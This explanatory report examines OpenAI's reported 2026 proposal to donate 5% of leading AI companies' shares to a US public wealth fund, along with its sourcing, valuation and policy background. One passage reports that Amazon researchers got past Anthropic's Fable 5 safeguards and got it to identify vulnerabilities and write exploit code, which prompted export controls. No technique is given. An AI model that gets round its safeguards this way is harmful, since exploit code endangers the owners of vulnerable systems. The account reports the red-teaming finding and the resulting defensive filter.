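# OpenAI's July 2026 proposal to give a US public wealth fund 5% of leading AI companies

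## What did OpenAI propose in July 2026?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed in 2026 that it and the other leading American AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report of 2 July that year. Americans would gain as the companies grew. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other executives at the company had suggested the idea to officials in Washington. Nearly all the detail of the 5% proposal comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

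A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who owns 5% of the shares has a 5% equity stake, which entitles them to 5% of whatever the company pays out to its owners and 5% of the price if somebody buys the whole business. The stake's value rises and falls with the company's, and unlike with a loan, nobody promises to pay it back. Ordinary shares usually also carry votes, which holders use to elect directors and approve large decisions such as a merger. Companies can also issue non-voting shares, which carry a financial claim but no vote.

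### The reported terms

OpenAI proposed that leading US AI companies each put 5% of their equity into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story (published by GMA as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*). The Alaska fund, a state-owned corporation started with oil revenue, pays residents a dividend every year. It is a sovereign wealth fund, meaning an investment fund that a state owns. OpenAI calls a national version a public wealth fund, and had floated the idea in a policy paper in April. Quartz lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that Altman and his colleagues expected to contribute.

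Many headlines described OpenAI as giving the stake to the Trump administration, which is less precise than the structure the Financial Times described. CNN's story, republished as Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026), is typical. Its headline names the administration as the recipient, but the text further down describes a fund like Alaska's. These could turn out to be very different arrangements, because shares in a separate fund with its own payout rules need not belong to the government of the day as shares in the Treasury do.

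OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), so the government would pay nothing for them. CNBC had already reported in early June that OpenAI would donate equity to finance an investment vehicle for Americans, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The proposal is vaguest about the other companies. OpenAI cannot commit its rivals' shares, and no outlet reported whether its own 5% depended on them contributing theirs. It is also unclear what a 5% stake in some of these companies would cover. Google's AI work is part of Alphabet, which also owns a search engine and an advertising business, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which launches rockets. A stake in either parent would include these other businesses. For a stake in the AI work alone, someone would first have to separate and value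 it.

### Where the $42.6 billion comes from

The dollar figure in the headlines is a single multiplication:

5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026. Ya Libnan's *OpenAI proposes handing 5% stake to the Trump administration* (2026) specifies that this was a post-money valuation, which includes the cash raised in the round.

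A post-money valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares, including those just issued. Suppose a company has 100 shares and an investor buys 10 new ones at $10 each. The company's 110 shares are now valued at $1,100, although the investor paid only $100 and nobody has offered to buy the other 100 shares at that price. OpenAI's $852 billion is also a post-money valuation, and 5% of it is $42.6 billion.

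A fund that received the shares in July 2026 could not have sold them for $42.6 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so the fund would have had to find private buyers, and private companies generally restrict who may buy. The fund would probably also have had to accept a lower price to sell so many shares. Applying the price from a late funding round to every share can also overstate what an ordinary share is worth. Investors in those rounds often get better terms than ordinary shareholders, such as a right to their money back first if the company sells for less than they hoped, and the price they pay partly reflects those terms.

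The dollar value of a 5% stake in OpenAI also changes quickly. In October 2025, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company and $25 billion for a 5% stake. Five months later, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. Its value could fall just as quickly, so the percentage describes the offer better than a dollar amount does.

An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, would settle some of this because the market would then set a price every trading day. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already filed confidentially for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. But when CNBC (2026) asked Altman on 9 July whether OpenAI would go public that year, he said he did not know.

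### Who would give up the shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished a restructuring that turned its business arm into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company. After the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the shares, which Fortune valued at $130 billion. Microsoft, an early investor, held 27%, and other investors and staff held the remaining 47%.

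The foundation controls OpenAI with fewer shares than Microsoft has because it has the right to appoint the company's board, regardless of how many shares it owns. A public fund with 5% of the votes would have had some say at shareholder meetings but no power to choose the directors.

The fund could get its 5% in two basic ways. OpenAI could issue new shares, which would dilute the existing owners, who would keep all their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. For the fund to end up with 5%, OpenAI would have to create about 5.26 new shares for every 100 that exist, and every current owner's percentage would shrink by a twentieth. Alternatively, one or more existing owners could give the fund shares they already have, and the other owners' percentages would not change. The table shows the resulting holdings under both options, starting from the October 2025 holdings and using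 the foundation as the example of a single donor.

| Owner | October 2025 | If OpenAI issues new shares | If the foundation alone donates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 24.7% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 25.65% | 27% |
| Other investors and staff | 47% | 44.65% | 47% |
| Public fund | none | 5% | 5% |

These percentages are illustrative. The March 2026 funding round brought in new investors. If OpenAI issued new shares to them, as companies normally do, each October shareholder's percentage had fallen somewhat by July.

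Companies routinely dilute their owners when they raise money. Owners accept this because buyers pay for the new shares, which leaves the owners with a smaller part of a richer company. A donation brings in no money. At the March valuation, the existing owners' combined holding would fall on paper from $852 billion to $809.4 billion, and the $42.6 billion difference is the value of the gift. The route chosen would only determine which owners bear that loss.

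If the foundation supplied the shares, it would be giving up charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan in 2025 that his office had secured concessions to ensure such assets are used for their intended purpose. He would presumably want to know whether a federal fund for all Americans fits that purpose. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, Microsoft and the other investors would bear most of the cost, and the July coverage reported no public agreement from any of them. The Next Web also raises the question of whether the foundation's control provisions would need renegotiating to accommodate a politically sensitive new shareholder.

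### How firm the evidence is

The story is less well sourced than its wide coverage suggests. Dozens of outlets carried it within a day or so, but most were retelling one Financial Times article. The proposal's central terms (the 5% stake, the Alaska-style vehicle and the matching contributions from other companies) come from two people the newspaper described as familiar with the talks. They called the talks "early conversations". Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report.

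*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, from Axios, cites a person familiar with the matter who described the talks as "very preliminary". The article says the goal is to get similar stakes from the other AI labs. It also mentions that shares might be placed in Trump Accounts, the tax-favoured investment accounts for American children, a detail most retellings omit. The article is useful support because a second newsroom found someone willing to confirm that the talks existed. However, readers can't tell whether this person was one of the two who spoke to the Financial Times, so the article may not add a third source.

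OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Tom's Hardware, and did not immediately respond to CNN or Reuters. The White House did not respond to them either. Neither had confirmed the terms on the record when the story came out. All of this fits an idea that executives had raised in conversation but nobody had yet drafted. It fits less well with The Next Web's description of the White House and OpenAI as edging "closer to a deal", especially since the same article says the sources gave no timeline.

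The Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed the stake with President Donald Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This claim also rests on the newspaper's reporting, not on a statement from any of the four men. Trump has publicly shown interest in the general idea, telling reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public". A news photograph shows him talking with Altman at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, but the coverage does not establish what they discussed. Lutnick was also dealing with OpenAI at the time over the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, which the company had delayed at the government's request six days before the story appeared.

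The fourth person was Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The evidence is stronger in his case because OpenAI confirmed that Altman met him in early June. Sanders had just announced a plan for the public to take 50% of the large AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told him he also wanted the public to have equity but could not support a figure that high. The claim that Altman favours some public shareholding is the easiest part of the July story to believe, because his company had published a version of the idea in April and he had argued for it to Sanders.

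### One per cent or five

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at "between 1 and 5 percent", while summaries of the same story by Reuters, CNN and Tom's Hardware all give 5%. The Free Press Journal article cites the Financial Times for the talks but gives no specific source for the 1% figure.

The range probably comes from an article published almost four weeks earlier. On 6 June, Axios' *Trump* (2026) said that people in the industry who liked the idea of a public fund would want to give up much less than Sanders's 50%, and that stakes of 1–5% "have been kicked around". This described what the industry might accept, not an offer from OpenAI, and somebody seems to have combined the two later. "Up to 5%" is still a fair description of the offer, since the parties had agreed on nothing and could have settled on less. But there is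 little evidence that OpenAI itself ever named 1%.

### Terms that nobody has reported

The largest gap in the July accounts is voting rights. None of them established whether the fund would hold voting or non-voting shares, or who would cast any votes. The Next Web lists voting rights and who would run the fund among the decisions still to be made. The Financial Times' sources thought a deal might need an act of Congress, in which case legislators would help decide both.

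It is also unclear when the fund could sell its shares. Large shareholders commonly agree not to sell for some months after an IPO, and a public fund might face a much longer ban, or a permanent one, if the purpose is for Americans to remain owners. A fund that could not sell would have only dividends to pass on, and OpenAI was in no position to pay any. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

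## Where did the idea of public shares in AI companies come from?

By the time of the July report, Altman had argued for more than eight years that Americans should be given a share in the country's wealth. In 2021 he favoured a yearly tax on every large American company, but by mid-2026, according to people who spoke to reporters, he was offering a one-off gift of shares from a few AI developers.

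### From a share of GDP to shares in companies

Altman posted an early version of the idea on his blog on 27 November 2017, according to Quartz. He was then president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. *American Equity* suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars per person and eventually total 10–20% of GDP. The plan would not give anyone shares in a company. Altman compared the United States to a joint-stock company, but he expected to fund the payments by changing the tax system and perhaps replacing some existing aid programmes.

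*Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay from 16 March 2021, introduced the idea of giving the public actual shares. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) expected AI to make many other things cheaper in a similar way by reducing the cost of labour, which makes up much of their cost. But cheaper labour also means lower pay for workers. More of the country's income would go to the owners of companies and land, so Altman wanted the government to tax companies and land instead of wages.

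He called his plan the American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value every year in their own shares. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value every year in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18.

Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He listed his assumptions, and they come out very close to that figure:

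| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling over ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall in response to the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, for 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

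More than a third of the payment comes from land, and the rest comes from American business as a whole. AI matters in this plan mainly because Altman expected it to make companies and land more valuable. He thought the dividend could be much higher if AI sped up growth.

The 15% fall is probably the weakest assumption. If a plot of land earns $5,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return, they will pay $100,000 for it. If the owner must also pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of the price, the rent has to cover 7.5% of the price, so buyers will pay only about $66,700, a third less. If land and company prices both fell by a third, the yearly payment would drop to about $10,700, which is still a large sum.

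Altman wanted companies to pay the tax in shares because they can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad, which makes a tax on profits easy to avoid. He also thought that shares would give citizens, investors and companies a common interest, since shareholders benefit whenever the company becomes more valuable. He added in passing that the government would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against goals such as protecting the environment and human rights.

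The 2021 tax would have cost OpenAI more than the 5% proposal. Altman suggested companies could pay by issuing new shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. At that rate, a company would have given away nearly 5% of itself after two years and about 22% after ten. Private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue would also have owed the tax, but they could let it build up for a limited number of years until they went public, or eventually settle it in cash. Altman proposed phasing the tax in, however, with the full rate applying only once GDP had grown by 50%.

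Altman discussed the essay early the next year at a seminar held by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He summed up his policy as "Make everybody an owner", according to the transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (GovAI, 2022). He also told the audience to take his technological predictions more seriously than his economic and policy ones, which he said were "probably bad".

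William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the aim but worried about how the government would run such a tax. He said that if it taxed companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a tax on companies is at least easier to run than a tax on people's wealth, because a company has a share price. This is a good answer for companies on a stock exchange, but it would not have helped much with OpenAI, which still had no market price in July 2026.

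### Trump's order and Altman's pitch in early 2025

Trump arrived at the idea of a national investment fund separately. He had raised it during his campaign, and on 3 February 2025, two weeks after he returned to office, he signed an executive order on a US sovereign wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Executive Action to Create Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2025). The order required only a plan for the fund. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Treasury and Commerce secretaries had 90 days to deliver it, including recommendations on where the fund's money would come from and how to invest it.

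The difficulty was finding the money. Alaska had oil revenue to put into its fund, whereas the federal government spends far more than it collects. Bessent proposed at the time to "monetize the asset side of the US balance sheet", as The Conference Board's *Policy Alert* (2025) quotes him, meaning that the government would try to earn more from things it already owned. Donated shares in AI companies would be a different way to fill a fund.

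Citing two anonymous people, the Washington news site NOTUS reported in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* (4 June 2026) that Altman first pitched public stakes in AI companies directly to Trump in early 2025 and had discussed the idea periodically with senior officials since then. NOTUS gave no exact date, so the pitch could have come before or after the executive order. There is no evidence that one led to the other.

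It is also unclear how much of the later plan Altman had in mind in 2025. The NOTUS sources described companies giving up shares voluntarily, but they were talking about the 2026 discussions. Altman may have started with something closer to the tax in his essay, or with no mechanism. Either way, he was talking to a president open to public shareholdings. By June 2026, Trump's administration had invested directly in at least 10 companies, according to NOTUS.

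### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI set out a version of the idea in early April 2026 in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper also covers taxes on robots and a four-day working week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week* (2026). *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, by Noema Magazine editor Nathan Gardels, includes the paper's passage on the Public Wealth Fund.

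OpenAI did not specify who would pay for the fund, as The Decoder pointed out at the time. It left politicians and the AI industry to decide how to "best seed the Fund", meaning how to provide its first assets. These could come from donated shares, a new tax or ordinary government spending. Gardels suggested the 2.5% share tax from Altman's 2021 essay, but that was his own idea. OpenAI's passage on the fund contains no tax rate or any other percentage, so the 5% figure must have come later.

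OpenAI was clearer about what the fund would buy, which was "diversified, long-term assets" that would include AI companies and "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying AI". All citizens would benefit, including people with no money in financial markets. OpenAI was more cautious about payments, saying that returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", which makes a dividend one option.

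The 5% proposal would produce a much narrower fund than the one described in April, at least at the start, because the donated shares would all come from companies that develop AI. If competition drove down the price of AI, developers might make little profit while the banks, hospitals and factories that use it did very well. The April fund would gain from its shares in these customers, but a fund holding only developers' shares would lose money even though AI had made the country richer. The narrower fund would also own shares in only a few companies, all in one industry, so a fall in AI share prices would affect everything it held.

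The two designs are compatible if the fund can sell its shares. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 June that donated shares would seed OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund. Such a fund could gradually sell some of them to buy shares in other businesses. If it had to keep its AI shares, it could diversify only with new money or dividends.

On the web page for its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked for feedback. It had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related policies.

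Some readers doubted the company's motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, noted that OpenAI published the paper while facing more competition and the pressures of an approaching IPO. Gardels also expected any large technology company's proposals to serve its own interests, but he thought people should take OpenAI's paper seriously because he considered it more comprehensive than anything politicians had produced.

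### The first ten days of June 2026

Public ownership of AI companies became a news story on 2 June, when Sanders announced his bill to take 50% of the largest ones through a one-time tax paid in their own shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by his Senate office, he wrote that this was "not an original idea". To support the bill, he quoted OpenAI's passage on the Public Wealth Fund and a similar proposal from Anthropic for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I."

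In these quotations, both companies supported public investment in AI, but neither agreed to give shares away. A sovereign wealth fund can instead buy shares at the market price, like any other investor.

Altman was in Washington that week to meet lawmakers and administration officials. He also spoke with Sanders about how their plans overlapped, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026), and rejected the 50% figure in that conversation. The two men's plans also differed on whether the government should force companies to hand over shares. On this point, Altman's 2021 essay was closer to Sanders's bill than to the voluntary donation OpenAI was now discussing.

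On 4 June, two days after Sanders's announcement, NOTUS cited three anonymous sources who said that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with major AI companies about the government acquiring some of their shares. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily. One source said the returns could pay for a public benefit such as a dividend to every American household. Several people warned that the deal might never happen, and the sources did not know what legal mechanism a company would use to transfer the shares.

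The White House declined to comment to NOTUS. An OpenAI spokeswoman referred the reporters to the April paper without confirming or denying that Altman had discussed shares with Trump. According to Fortune, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times soon confirmed that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake well before Sanders's announcement. The offer therefore did not begin as an attempt to head off Sanders's bill, though the bill may have made a deal more urgent for OpenAI.

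Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was interested. He described how the public might receive "pieces" of the companies and told reporters, "I have spoken to all of them" (Fortune, 2026). He said he wanted to invite the companies to the White House as soon as the following week. When a reporter asked about dividends, he answered "We'll see", according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces' of Major AI Companies*. NOTUS treated his remarks as confirmation that he had been discussing the idea for more than a year, but the words it quoted confirm only that he had talked to executives, not when the talks began.

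Several of the companies seem to have been unaware of any such talks. Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that the president's claim had surprised some leading firms (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). One anonymous person had already told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration. Trump may have been counting conversations about AI in general. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had held discussions at the White House in April, though these may not have been about shares. It is also possible that Trump was exaggerating.

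The companies' surprise matters because the 5% proposal depended on all of them contributing. If the reports are right, Altman had been promoting a plan to officials for over a year, but in early June the administration had yet to consult at least some of the other companies whose shares it would need.

On 10 June, Trump told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that "the public will become very rich" and that he thought the companies would agree (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*). Mitchell added that, according to other reports, executives had not yet received invitations to the meeting Trump had promised.

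Trump gave popularity as a reason for the plan on both occasions. On 5 June he said that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better", and on 10 June he said that the plan would make AI "very popular". AI companies had reason to want this, since 55% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll cited by NOTUS expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Altman had made a similar argument about politicians in 2021, when he predicted that policymakers who adopted his fund early would become "enormously popular".

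Prominent figures on both the left and the right wanted a much larger stake. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a critic of technology companies, told NOTUS that the government should refuse "tip money" and take 50%, the same share that Sanders wanted.

### Bessent and Lutnick's different preferences

Trump's cabinet had not settled who should hold the shares. Later in June, people familiar with the talks told Semafor, for *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, that Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which belong to individual children. They said Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, in which a public body would hold the shares together on behalf of the country.

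The February 2025 order had put both men in charge of planning a sovereign wealth fund. Lutnick's preference fits that work better than Bessent's does, but Bessent was publicly promoting Trump Accounts at the time. In an interview published on 24 June, he presented them as a response to the 38% of American households that have no stake in the stock market, according to Fortune (2026). This makes Semafor's account of his preference more believable but doesn't directly confirm it, because he was describing the accounts' general purpose, and the accounts invest in index funds, which hold small amounts of many companies.

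Altman's earlier writing offers some support for both approaches. His American Equity Fund would have put shares directly into citizens' accounts, which is closer to what Bessent wanted, though the recipients would have been adults. The Public Wealth Fund in OpenAI's April paper would have pooled its investments and might have paid out the returns, which is closer to what Lutnick preferred and to the Alaska model in the July report.

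Semafor's sources said these discussions took place before the government's export controls on Anthropic caused further turmoil in the industry. The administration had made no decision, and Trump had still not held his meeting with the chief executives. Semafor described the idea as an "extremely tough sell" for most of the industry beyond OpenAI.

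## Was the offer a response to Washington's delay of GPT-5.6?

Altman had reportedly been pitching public shareholdings since early 2025, before the government had restricted the release of any model, and no source reports that he offered shares in return for permission to launch. The timing made the offer look like a way to win freedom to release models, because the Financial Times reported the 5% proposal six days after OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI also had a new reason to want the administration's goodwill, since officials had shown in June that they could keep a finished model off the market.

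### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic was the first company affected. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, so Anthropic needed a government licence before any foreign person could use them. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

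The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including some from other companies, and reported that they could do the same tasks. If so, the controls did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers.

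Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026), and that another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments.

Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. For this one, Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of certain countries.

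*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found that several of these steps were new. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on a server. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software is not an export, provided the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS had none. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners from every country.

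The government could reply that access to a model is sometimes as good as a copy, because a developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the rules take the opposite approach in a similar case. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

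Commerce eased the controls on 26 June by allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and lifted them completely on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, in which he wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks.

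### The request to OpenAI

The federal government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Altman told staff on 24 June that the model would start as a limited preview because of this request, according to The Information. A source told Axios that the request came from the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

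Lutnick spoke to Altman about the model the same day, but accounts of what Lutnick wanted differ in tone. Axios' source said he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said he called Altman to warn him against releasing it publicly without approval from government agencies. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither mentions a specific threat. In both, however, Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, expected OpenAI to wait for an approval that no published rule required.

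Trump had ruled out such a requirement three weeks earlier. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. The order's section on model testing states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

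OpenAI would still have found it hard to refuse. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman, and another letter could have done the same to GPT-5.6, at least until a court stopped it. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the emerging system "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

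The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described a looser process, in which it shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. The company said it did not want this to become the long-term default, but had agreed because it thought a preview was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

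CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to the general public on 9 July. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release models. The official is correct about the law, but this account is hard to reconcile with a preview whose customers the government had to approve.

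No published document sets out any conditions for the release. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but he did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

### Altman's article and his proposed forum

On 1 July, the day before it reported the 5% proposal, the Financial Times published an article by Altman about who should govern AI. He argued that AI companies build the technology, but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", as quoted by Axios. In June, before news of the GPT-5.6 delay, he had made almost the same argument at the G7, a summit of seven large democracies. He told leaders there, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*.

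His main proposal was a US-led international forum. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), government representatives and independent technical experts would use it to set standards and assess the capabilities and dangers of AI systems. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman also thought the forum could restrain AI companies when commercial pressure tempted them to race ahead unsafely. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees civilian nuclear energy.

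Nuclear inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but outsiders see very little of how a company trains a model in its data centres. SiliconANGLE therefore considered enforcement the open question.

Other AI executives wanted more oversight, but of different kinds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Altman's plan with those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory.

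Altman publicly accepted government testing, telling CNBC that it was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", but he objected to the improvised process OpenAI had just been through. An international forum would have taken far too long to set up to help with GPT-5.6, but it might have made later releases more predictable.

Axios speculated that the forum and the stake were connected, since having an international body set the standards could let the US government own shares in AI companies without regulating them so heavily itself. It did not attribute this idea to Altman.

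### Was there a trade?

The best evidence for a connection is that the same officials dealt with both matters. Altman said he had discussed the release of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick and Bessent, and the Financial Times reported that he had brought up the 5% stake with both men. Lutnick's department had taken Anthropic's models off the market and was testing OpenAI's. Trump's June order had also given Bessent's Treasury a leading role in designing the permanent testing system. Even if nobody mentioned the two subjects in the same meeting, Altman was offering something attractive to people whose decisions could badly hurt his company.

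At least one investor suspected that it was. The investor, who had money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. But Axios does not suggest that the investor knew what happened in the talks.

The six-day gap is weaker evidence than it first appears because it ends on the date the Financial Times published its story, not the date Altman made the offer. NOTUS reported on 4 June that officials were discussing shares with AI companies. That was eight days before the controls on Anthropic and about three weeks before news of the GPT-5.6 delay, so the delay cannot have caused those talks.

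Altman's first reported pitch is even harder to explain as a response to release controls. On its first day in office in January 2025, the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results. An AI company then had little reason to offer the government anything in return for permission to launch a model.

This does not settle what Altman wanted in 2026, since he could have found a new use for an old idea. The 5% figure and the plan for every leading company to contribute became public only after Washington had begun to worry about powerful models. Anthropic says it began working with the government on the approach behind the June order about ten weeks before the end of June, so the industry probably expected some kind of review by late April. The proposal may have become more useful to OpenAI as Washington's concern grew.

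An explicit trade of shares for the release of GPT-5.6 would also have suited OpenAI poorly. The company needed a decision within weeks, but a transfer of shares might have required an act of Congress. And if every leading company gave 5%, OpenAI's competitors would presumably have earned the same favour. OpenAI could have hoped for some credit for suggesting the plan, or for easier treatment of the whole industry, but neither would have been a reliable way to get one model released in early July.

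The release kept to the schedule Altman had set out before the Financial Times story. In his memo of 25 June, he hoped for a general launch a "couple of weeks later", and it came exactly two weeks later. These dates don't suggest that the offer sped up the decision, but they don't rule out that it helped, because the officials had known about the idea for some time.

Anthropic's case suggests that a company did not have to give the government shares to get its models back on the market. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company improved its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*.

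OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic, which received an order after its launch rather than a request before it. But OpenAI's prior contact with officials is a simpler explanation than the stake offer. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials had already seen what the new model could do.

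On 9 July Altman told CNBC that reports about the 5% stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but Smillie, who described the interview, did not say which details Altman disputed. Altman's comment is too vague to count as a denial that he made an offer, or as evidence about his motives.

OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have offered the shares in exchange for approval. It is plausible that the company wanted goodwill, but this is difficult to prove. It also had other possible motives, including its planned stock market listing.

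### The August testing framework

The value of goodwill depended partly on what would replace the improvised process. On the day the 5% story appeared, the Financial Times also reported that the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Those talks gave OpenAI a more direct way to influence the rules than offering shares.

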